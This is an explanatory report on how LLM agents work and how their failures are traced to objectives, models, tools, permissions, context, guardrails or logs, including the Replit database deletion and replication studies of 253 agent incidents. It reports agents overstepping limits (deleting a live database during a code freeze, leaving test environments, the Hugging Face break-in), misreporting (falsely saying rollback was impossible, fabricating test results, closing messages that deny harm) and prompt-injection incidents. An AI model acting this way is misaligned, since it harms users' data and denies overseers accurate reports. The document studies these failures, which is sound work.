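# Where an AI agent's failures come from: objectives, model errors, tool access, missing context, guardrails and logs

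## The parts of an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) decides which software tools to call and acts on the results. An LLM is a neural network that takes in text and returns a continuation. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, update records and make payments. The term "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reserves it for a model that directs its own steps and tool use "rather than following a fixed script". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges the lack of consensus and lists common features: some independent planning, and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user.

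When an LLM agent sends money to the wrong person or deletes the wrong file, the cause may be the instructions it was given, a model error, the access its tools gave it, missing information, or a failed check. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how an agent works, which is simpler than the word "agent" suggests.

### The loop

The model only produces text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, defines the LLM as a network that takes a context, returns a completion and "never acts on its own". The rest of the agent is ordinary code around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness sends text to the model, reads the output, and carries out any actions it specifies.

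The context is all the text the model receives before it chooses its next action. At the start, it contains the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), descriptions of the available tools, and the task. The model then returns either an answer in plain words or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model returns a request for the tool "get_weather" with the value "Paris". The developer's code fetches the temperature and sends it back, and the model then writes a sentence about it. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* also describes a process in which the model requests the call and the developer's code runs it.

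The harness can check a tool call before executing it, then allow it, refuse it, or hold it for a person to review. If the call passes, the harness executes it, appends the result to the context and sends the full context back to the model. It also logs the step. The loop ends when the model returns text without a tool call. The small coding agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) also stops when it reaches a cap on the number of passes.

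The model keeps no memory of its own from one pass to the next. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness of OpenAI's coding agent therefore resends the entire conversation with every request, including all earlier tool calls and their results. This makes the context keep growing, but every model has a maximum context length. When space runs short, the harness replaces older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after each tool result whether compaction is due.

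### Six parts, and who controls them

In an invented example, an online shop for household goods uses a refund agent. A software company built the agent on a model from an AI laboratory, and customers write to it through a chat window. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email, but a person must approve refunds above £100.

Four parties are involved in this agent: the model developer (the laboratory), the product builder (the software company), the deploying organisation (the shop) and the user (the customer). One firm can fill several of these roles, and IMDA also includes separate providers of platforms and tools. Together, the four parties control the agent's six parts.

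The objective is what people ask the agent to achieve. In the refund agent, it comes from the shop's standing instructions ("refund customers whose goods arrived damaged or never arrived, then confirm by email") and the customer's own message. In OpenAI's interface, every piece of text has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. A shop's rule should therefore outweigh a customer's demand, but the roles don't guarantee that it will.

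The model belongs to its developer, whose training shapes what it knows and how it tends to respond. The product builder chooses the model and can swap it for another. The shop and its customers usually have no say in how the model is trained or which one is used.

Tools are the functions that the harness can run at the model's request. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act on other systems, for instance by updating a record or sending a message. The order lookup fetches data, while the refund and email tools act on other systems. Permissions are everything the agent's credentials allow, whether or not anyone intended it. The builder writes the tools, but the shop supplies the key to its payment account, and that key may well allow refunds of any size on any order.

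The builder's small design choices matter a good deal. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the code already knows. If the customer has picked her order from a menu, the refund function can take the order number from the menu, so the model can't get it wrong. Some products also give users some control. In Anthropic's own apps, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", but the shop's customer has no such setting.

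Nobody fully controls the context. The builder decides what kinds of material the harness puts into it, but the material itself comes from the shop, the customer and the tools. A tool that reads email or web pages can return text written by strangers.

A guardrail is any check meant to prevent or stop a harmful action, from a sentence in the instructions to a hard limit in code. The £100 rule could be either, but in the invented shop it is code. The harness compares the refund amount with the limit before it runs the refund tool, whatever the model has written. The builder supplies this check and the shop sets the limit. The model developer also adds guardrails through training.

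The log is the stored record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals. The builder decides what the harness writes down, and the shop usually decides how long to keep it. The model's supplier also has some influence. In the Codex loop that Bolin describes, the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

Agents can be divided up in other ways. Anthropic counts four components (model, harness, tools, environment) and puts both instructions and guardrails inside the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, splits the harness itself into six parts. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer of governance as well as engineering, which seems right, since an organisation has to do much of what it can do about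 an agent through the harness. For finding faults, though, it helps to keep instructions and guardrails separate, because a shop that wrote a poor instruction and a builder whose limit failed to trigger have made different mistakes that need different repairs.

### A £40 refund, step by step

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked, gives her order number (1182), and asks for her money back. The harness adds her message to the context, after the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the three tools, and sends everything to the model.

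The model first requests a lookup of order 1182. The check allows it because a lookup changes nothing. The harness queries the shop's database and adds the result to the context. On the second pass, the model uses the order details to request a refund of £40. The harness confirms that this is within the £100 limit and needs no approval, then uses the shop's credentials to instruct the payment company, which moves the money. On the third pass, the model requests a confirmation email, and the harness sends it. On the fourth, the model replies to the customer without requesting a tool, so the loop stops.

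| Step | What the context gains | What the log gains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the customer's message | The same text, the time, the customer's account, the versions of the model and the instructions |
| Order lookup | The request; the result: one kettle, £40, delivered, not yet refunded | Request and result with times; the check's verdict: read-only, allowed |
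| Refund | The request for £40 on order 1182; the result: accepted, with a payment reference | Request and result with times; the verdict: under £100, no approval needed; the credential that the harness used |
| Email | The request with the full text; the result: sent | Request and result with times; the recipient's address; the verdict: allowed |
| Reply | The closing sentence to the customer | The same sentence; the time; the reason the loop ended |

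The two columns overlap heavily, but the context and the log serve different purposes. The model's next output depends on the context, which may shrink through compaction or disappear when the chat closes. The log is for people to read afterwards, and it includes things that the model's work never required, such as the result of each check and the credential used for each payment. An agent can run normally without a log, so a missing one may go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

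If the kettle had cost £140, the run would have paused before the refund. OpenAI documents an approval procedure for its agent toolkit in which the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, the application approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes from its saved state. In the shop, a member of staff would check the order and the amount, then approve or reject the refund, and the log would record their name and the time.

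### How an agent's failure differs from a chatbot's

A chatbot answers questions, and its errors are errors in text. Suppose a bug in the shop's lookup tool makes it return the total for the whole basket under the label "price". The customer bought a toaster along with the kettle, and the basket came to £90. A chatbot using that figure would tell her that the shop owes her £90. She might rely on that statement, which could cause trouble, but no money would move until a person acted.

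The agent requests a £90 refund. The amount is under the £100 limit, so the check passes and the payment goes out before anyone has read the agent's reply. Reading the reply afterwards is a poor substitute for reading it beforehand, and it may not cover everything that happened. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and that it may end by reporting only that the work is done.

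The error also carries into later steps. The result "accepted, £90" enters the context, and the confirmation email repeats the figure. If the customer writes back, the context now contains a price of £90, a refund of £90 and an email about £90, which all agree because they come from the same wrong number. IMDA gives a similar supply-chain example, in which a stock figure the model made up leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

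Feedback can also help the model correct mistakes. If the lookup returns "no such order", the model can ask the customer to check the number. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to diagnose agent failures, observes that capable agents may correct an early mistake before it ruins the task. The most worrying errors are those that look like ordinary results, since nothing else in the context contradicts them.

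### Fault, symptom and harm

Distinguishing faults, symptoms and harm makes cases like this clearer. A fault is a defect in one of the parts, or in how they fit together, that can lead the agent to act wrongly. In this case, the fault is the mislabelled price. A symptom is an observable sign of a problem, such as a bank statement showing £90 for a £40 kettle. Harm is the resulting loss or injury, which here is the shop's loss of £50.

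The fault, the symptom and the harm do not always occur together. A customer who bought only the kettle gets the right refund because her basket total equals its price, so the fault causes no symptom or harm. If the basket came to £160, the request would go to a member of staff, who might well notice that the shop sells no kettle at that price. There would then be a symptom but no harm. If the £90 goes out and nobody compares it with the order, the shop suffers the harm while the symptom goes unnoticed in its accounts.

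The definition of harm used here is narrower than some, such as IMDA's list of negative outcomes, which includes erroneous and unauthorised actions alongside data breaches and disruption to other systems. Here, a wrong action is not in itself a harm. Whether it becomes one depends on what it affects and whether anyone can undo it in time.

Software engineers have long made similar distinctions between faults, errors and failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) argues that agents need more than this older vocabulary, because responsibility is spread over models, prompts, memory, tools and people. In its example of a failed tool call, the model may have invented a wrong value, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have returned garbled data that the agent failed to check. The £90 refund could likewise have come from a bug in the lookup tool, a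 model that misread a correct record, or an instruction to "refund the order" from someone who meant the item. Assigning a failure to one part is therefore harder than the list of parts suggests.

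## How a failure is traced to one part

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers make software by describing what they want. Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, and was posting about the experiment. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

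Lemkin had given the agent rules against this. SFist (2025) reported a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He had also told it not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of The Register's report. Whatever form the freeze took, it didn't stop the command from reaching the database.

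Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission. It replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when queries returned empty results. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that contained the accusation.

The agent also stated, falsely, that nobody could restore the data. It said a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, would fail because every version of the database was gone. LatestLY reproduces the post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, and The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results and fake data as well.

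Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. (A production database is the live one that real users depend on.)

### Different causes, different repairs

The agent broke an explicit rule, so a model error would explain the deletion. In that case, the fix would be more training or a different model.

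Excessive permissions explain the deletion just as well. Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, so credentials meant for testing could reach live records. A separate development database would have protected those records no matter which model was used. Neither Lemkin nor the model's developer could have provided one, because Replit controlled how its product connected to databases.

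The agent may also have misunderstood its task. It had a rule against changes, but its unfinished work seemed to require a database change, and it may have treated that work as permission. In that case, the fix is to change the instructions or use a planning mode that prevents such a misunderstanding from causing damage.

Replit's announcement covers permissions and planning, but a company's choice of repair doesn't show what caused the failure. Replit could separate its databases within days, whereas retraining a model takes much longer and may be someone else's responsibility. Any of these repairs would probably have saved the records. An investigator therefore can't identify a single root cause without first stating a rule for choosing among several contributing factors.

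The false statement about the rollback should be traced separately because it came after the deletion and so can't have caused it. It could still have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had accepted it. He told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such a reply.

### Sorting failures into types

Researchers with many failures to explain usually start by sorting them. *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a well-known scheme for systems in which several agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, agents working at cross purposes, and failure to check the work or to stop at the right time.

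Human annotators who applied MAST to the same records reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A value of 0.88 is high and means that the annotators understood the categories in the same way. They could still miss the same cause. For example, two people could both file the Replit deletion under "ignored an instruction" and overlook the shared database.

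MAST also leaves out many failures, because many agents work alone and many failures start in the software around them. Li and colleagues built a broader scheme with 65 failure types and applied it to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. About 63% of the GitHub failures fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. However, MAST draws finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

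The two collections point to different parts of the agent.

| Kind of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service or tool failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Any failure while carrying out the steps | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Someone who read only the papers would try to improve planning and reasoning, while someone who read only GitHub would repair tools and connections. The GitHub reader would also attribute failures to outside conditions (47.5% of episodes) almost as often as to the agent's own behaviour (51.7%).

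Li and colleagues rightly warn against treating either set of figures as the true frequency of failures. A broken connection is more likely to be reported than a mediocre plan, because it produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a bug report, while a user may put up with a mediocre result. The team's GitHub searches also favoured visible breakdowns, because they used terms such as "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool". Papers are biased too, since researchers tend to write about failures that raise interesting questions about reasoning.

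The contrast between the collections held up in several checks, including when Li and colleagues dropped the ten largest projects and when they limited the comparison with GitHub to 22 empirical studies of LLM agents. So the two bodies of evidence do differ, but the checks can't explain why, because neither shows whether a missing failure went unreported or never happened.

Agreement on the labels was also lower than for MAST. Two people who independently labelled 150 GitHub failures reached a kappa of 0.65 on the type of failure and 0.71 on whether the agent, outside conditions or a mixture was responsible. In the first trials, before the team rewrote its labelling rules, agreement was about 0.3 to 0.4. Only 0.8% of the GitHub episodes were labelled "mixed". If the Replit deletion is at all typical, that figure is probably too low, perhaps because people writing bug reports tend to settle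 on one cause once someone has found a fix that works.

Li and colleagues checked whether their labels predict where the repair belongs. Of the 50 episodes they inspected, 17 had a visible fix. All ten failures they had blamed on outside conditions were repaired outside the agent, and four of the seven they had blamed on the agent were repaired inside it. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the material the annotators read included descriptions of fixes.

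### Finding the responsible step

Knowing the type of failure isn't enough to find the step where a run went wrong. Runs can be long, so researchers have tried using language models to read the trace (the sequence of messages, tool calls and results) and find that step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested methods for tracing failures in *Which agent causes task failures and when?* (2025), using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. These results come from the models of early 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so the figures are a better guide to the difficulty of the problem than to current performance.

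Tracing a failure is difficult partly because the decisive step may not look like a mistake. Bi and colleagues observed that capable agents can correct an early error, so the first visible error may be harmless. In the £90 refund for a £40 kettle, every step the model took was reasonable given a mislabelled price. A method that has to name one of the model's steps would probably choose the refund request, although the bug was in the lookup tool.

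Reading a trace also doesn't establish what caused a failure. A reader can see that the agent ran a command after receiving an ambiguous instruction, but not what it would have done with a clear one. To find out, someone has to clarify the instruction and run the agent again.

### Rebuilding an incident without its suspected cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, applied this idea to incidents in the news. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline from a public report, using invented data. It also makes a matched control, a second copy that lacks only the reported cause, and runs agents in both copies.

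The method treats a report as a claim with five parts: a task $T$, an environment $E$, a hazard $H$, an action $a^*$ and a harm $h$. A hazard is a feature of the environment that turns an ordinary action into a harmful one. For a given model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The symbol $do$ means that the experimenter sets the hazard. This matters because a company that lets an agent share its live database may be careless in other ways too, so comparing such companies with more careful ones would mix together the effects of all those differences. Changing one feature in a copy of the environment avoids this problem.

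In the Replit rebuild, the user reports that the search for executives in a demonstration application is broken. The standing instructions declare a code freeze. The test and production versions share a database, as documented in a project file. The automated tests begin by recreating that database's table of executives, so an agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 production records. The control keeps the same task, freeze and tools, but its tests use a temporary database.

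Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The estimate of $\tau$ is the difference between these rates, about 50 percentage points when pooled over five models.

The pooled figure, however, does not show how much the models differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in the main runs or in 60 repeated sessions. By the formula Wang and colleagues use, its true rate in this environment is probably below about 6%. GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in none of its three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of three. The remaining two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, must therefore account for most of the wiped databases.

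Two of the earlier explanations for the Replit deletion therefore remain possible. Removing the shared database prevented the harm, and so did using a model that respected the freeze. The experiment shows that the shared database can be a cause, but not that it was the only one. It also doesn't test whether misunderstanding the task was a cause, because both copies contain the same request and the same freeze.

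Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct a mechanism when a report doesn't give one, so the rebuilt mechanism may also differ from the original. Fortune's account, for example, mentions unauthorised commands and empty query results, but no test suite.

Several checks guard against a badly built test. A deliberately reckless script must cause harm in the copy with the hazard but not in the control, and the files, tools and prompts of the two copies must differ only in the hazard. A model from a different vendor also reviews whether an agent doing the task normally would meet the hazard, and whether the builder has added pressure or hints that are not in the report.

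Ordinary code checks whether harm occurred by inspecting the final state of the files, database rows, payments and sent mail. The agent's closing message doesn't count because it can omit or deny the harm, as it did in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### What 253 reports contain

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. They checked the reports against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two reports conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Of the 244 that passed, 199 were eligible for replication because an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm and rebuilding the incident wouldn't require training a model.

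Each eligible incident received one root cause.

| Root cause | What the label means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent followed text from a web page, email, file or similar source as if it were an order | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 27 |
| Goal overreach | It pursued its goal beyond its scope, for instance by leaving a test environment | 27 |
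| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | A tool or package was malicious, or changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 |
| Fabrication | It stated something false and someone relied on it | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error grew into the harm | 2 |
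| Manipulation | Someone in the conversation persuaded or pressured it | 1 |

Untrusted instructions, the root cause behind prompt injection, account for 41% of the 199 incidents, but most of those cases were demonstrations. Security researchers staged 89 of the 199 incidents on real products to prove that an attack was possible, and 76 of those 89 were prompt injections.

Of the 72 incidents that did harm in actual use, only two were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), followed by goal overreach (10) and instruction disregard (7). The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 cases.

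As with papers and GitHub, the leading cause depends on the source of the cases. The 72 real cases better show what has gone wrong for users, but they probably undercount attacks, because people notice a deleted database at once but may never find out that their agent forwarded a file to a thief.

### How often the harm came back

The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models in them, three times per condition. With the hazard present, harm rates were 18% for GPT-5.6-luna, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.6-sol, 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the controls, which lacked the hazard, no model exceeded 1%. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it.

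Every session placed the agent in front of a trap that had already caught another agent, so the rates of a fifth and a third don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. The comparison does show that the trap mattered, because nearly all the harm disappeared when the trap was removed.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 replications. The five current models caused harm in 57 of them (53%) during the main runs. The team reproduced the harm in another 23 only after switching to older or weaker models, and in 16 more after changing the build, for instance by allowing more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product. The 89% is therefore the share of replications in which some model repeated the mistake in some version of the rebuild.

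Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models explained 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the environment and the task matter more than the model. That seems right when choosing among current models, but the 23 incidents that only older or weaker models repeated suggest that better models have eliminated some failures.

The same approach can be used to examine a single run. The team cut 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, five times with nothing changed and five times under each of several single edits, such as restating a rule, removing the request for the step, or adding a warning about the hazard. The warning also lowered harm in wider tests. At least one edit removed the harm in 118 sessions. In 62 of those, two or more edits each removed it on their own,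 so about half of the sessions with an identifiable cause had more than one. The Replit deletion was similar, since either a separate database or a more careful model might have been enough to prevent it.

### Weak points in the method

Models did most of the labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered six questions about each incident, including what the root cause was and whether an attacker was present. They disagreed on at least one question in 134 incidents, and GPT-5.6-luna settled most of those disputes. One of the researchers then read 30 incidents and agreed with the labelled root cause every time, but people who have already seen an answer may be inclined to accept it.

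In a stricter check, GPT-5.6-luna relabeled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the earlier labels. It chose the same root cause in 55 and agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66. The check isn't fully independent, because this model had also been the arbiter, but it suggests that the finding about attackers is more reliable than the individual root causes. Even if all six disagreements were really attacks, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker.

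The rule for choosing among causes has a larger effect. When a report names several, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. They use "unchecked authority" only when nothing else fits. Both rules lead the labellers to record what the agent did more often than what people had allowed it to do. Excessive permissions therefore probably contributed to many more incidents than the 27 labelled "unchecked authority".

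The Replit incident shows that a failure's label can differ greatly from its tested cause. The labelling guide uses breaking a code freeze as its example of instruction disregard, which fits Lemkin's case. The rebuild, however, tests the shared database as the cause. Both are defensible, but they would lead an engineer to examine different parts of the agent.

Without access to company logs, the team also has to guess much of what came before the harmful action. Public reports rarely give the model's version, the standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the last tool output. The team never reproduced twelve of the incidents. Seven of those were deletions or cloud failures whose reports describe the destructive command but little of the session before it. A report may still be true if the team can't reproduce the incident, and reproducing it shows only that it could have happened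 as described.

The result for a single incident is less reliable than the totals. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents from the written records alone, its versions led to harm at about the same overall rate as the originals (11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33). But the rebuilt and original versions matched on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. In seven other replications, the control differed from the incident in more than the hazard, so those other differences may explain part of the measured effect.

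The collection contains only incidents that someone chose to publish. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, which probably reflects their number of users and their openness more than their safety. The totals include failures that both companies published from their own tests.

### The Swedish television season

A headline may establish little about the cause of a failure, as a deletion in Sweden shows. In 2026, the broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from November to 2027 because the edited episodes had vanished. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Other outlets ran the story under headlines such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

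TV4's account changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an "independently acting" agent was responsible and pointed to a failed backup. Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI".

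Wang and colleagues count the report that an AI agent erased a TV show's entire season as one of two that conflicted with their sources. That is a sensible decision for a catalogue, because a named broadcaster's investigation carries more weight than anonymous sources. The investigation isn't proof, though, because TV4 had commissioned the show and had an interest in how the story came out. Digital Trends also interpreted the programme director's remarks as not ruling AI out, in *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

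"Human error" and "an agent deleted the files" could both be true. If an employee gave an agent more access than it needed, or asked it to clear space on the wrong drive, one investigator might blame the employee and another the agent. Alternatively, an employee might have deleted the files by hand.

The failed backup is the least disputed part of the story, and it explains why the loss was so severe. A rollback restored Lemkin's records, but Mastiff, which still had the raw footage, had to edit the whole season again. A record of which account issued the deletion and what prompted it might settle who or what removed the files, but TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

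## Vague and incomplete objectives

A root-cause label such as "wrong target" describes what an agent did, but sometimes the fault lies in the request behind the action.

An objective is underspecified when it leaves open something the requester cares about. It is misspecified when the stated measure of success differs from what the requester wants. Overreach is a fault in the agent's conduct and occurs when the agent goes outside the scope of the task to reach the goal.

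Suppose the household-goods shop replaces its refund rule with the objective "keep customers happy". A customer writes that her new kettle works but she no longer likes the colour. Under the old rule, she wouldn't have got a refund, since the kettle arrived undamaged. The new objective is underspecified because it doesn't specify how much the shop will spend to keep her happy, so a full refund, a £5 voucher and a kind refusal would all fit.

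The shop might then define happiness as the star rating that customers give at the end of a chat. This is precise, but an agent could raise the ratings by refunding every customer, which would put the shop out of business. The objective is now misspecified, so the shop has to change the measure. More detail about how to calculate the rating wouldn't help.

Suppose that, while looking up the kettle, the agent notices that 40 other customers' deliveries were late and refunds them all. The shop's credentials allow this, and each payment is under the £100 limit. But the shop meant the agent to deal only with the customer who had written in, so this is overreach. It could have happened under the old refund rule too, because overreach doesn't require a bad objective. A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents with an impossible task broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

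### A choice or a fact

A vague objective is easy to confuse with a missing fact, because in both cases the agent lacks something it needs. One way to tell them apart is to imagine asking the requester for what is missing. If the requester would have to make a choice rather than just supply a fact, the objective was vague.

Someone with authority has to choose how much the shop should spend on a customer who dislikes her kettle's colour. If the shop has a returns policy, the number of days customers have to return goods is already a fact, and the builder can supply it by giving the agent the policy.

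The same request can be vague in one organisation and only lack context in another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to "show churned users", meaning customers who had stopped using a product. The request didn't define churn, so the agent listed everyone who hadn't logged in for 30 days. The organisation had its own definition, so the agent was missing a fact. At a company that had never settled on a definition, the same request would have been vague.

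### Why defaults cause trouble

The 30-day rule shows how a model typically fills a gap. A database query needs a definite condition, and a tool call needs a value in every required field. If the context doesn't supply the value, the model tends to produce one that is common in similar text. The resulting query looks competent, and nothing in it marks the 30 as a guess.

Most defaults are useful because they spare the requester needless questions, such as which currency a British shop uses. Defaults do harm when the requester wants something unusual or leaves out something that seemed too obvious to mention.

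Suppose a company tells an agent to "cut our cloud bill", meaning what the company pays to rent computers and storage. The agent finds three possible actions, shown below with monthly figures invented for this example.

| Action | Saving on the bill | Cost elsewhere | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off idle test servers | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Move old files to slower storage | £3,000 | £500 in staff time | £2,500 |
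| Delete the backups | £5,000 | £12,000 in expected losses | −£7,000 |

The expected loss assumes a 2% chance each month that the company will need its backups, and a loss of £600,000 if they are gone. If $s(a)$ is the saving from action $a$ and $c(a)$ is its cost elsewhere, the true value is

$$v(a) = s(a) - c(a)$$

An agent that can take only one action will delete the backups if it maximises $s$ and move the old files if it maximises $v$. Moving the files leaves the company £9,500 a month better off than deleting the backups. If the agent that maximises $s$ can take all three actions, it will save £10,000 but leave the company £2,500 worse off than if it had done nothing.

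The bill gives $c(a)$ a weight of zero, so no cost elsewhere, however large, can outweigh one more pound of saving. Backups are an obvious target because the bill includes their cost but not their benefit. A more capable agent that searches more options is more likely to find an action that lowers the bill at a greater cost elsewhere, unless it takes account of what the request omitted.

If a manager made this request in passing, it was underspecified, and adding "but keep the backups" would fix it for this case. If the company judges the agent by the bill alone, the objective is misspecified, and forbidding one harmful action still leaves the agent with a reason to look for another that lowers the bill.

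### Removing details from a task

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how missing details affect agents, using 500 GitHub issues (bug reports or change requests) that human reviewers had already judged complete. A model rewrote each issue as a short summary that left out much of the technical detail. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with access to a simulated user, a second model that used the full issue to answer the agent's questions.

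Every model did worse when given only the summary, and recovered part of the loss by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full information. However, the instructions in this test required the models to ask questions.

In a second test, the agents received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. When the instruction merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked them about 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full issues. When the instruction stressed that questions were critical to success, it asked about 82% of the summaries and 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, even when strongly encouraged. Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged, asked about nearly every issue, whether it had the full version or a summary.

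Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same difficulty. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from early 2026 on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details, and the agent could question a simulated colleague. The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given every detail. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved about 39%. The best result on the programming tasks was about a tenth.

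The drop is this steep partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Ordinary work is more forgiving. Still, the models could easily have asked, but they often guessed instead. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing trouble but often failed to act on it. In 45% of its failures that the team classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

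Asking every question at the start doesn't solve the problem either, because some gaps appear only once the work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A person writing the request would probably miss many of the same gaps for the same reason.

Both experiments mix missing choices with missing facts. A summary in *Ambig-SWE* may lack an error message, which is a fact, or the behaviour the user wants, which may be a choice. The results therefore show that agents handle incomplete requests badly, but not how much of the problem comes from vague objectives.

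*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It has 48 tasks, each written in seven versions. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. Five recent models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

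| Fault in the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
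| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

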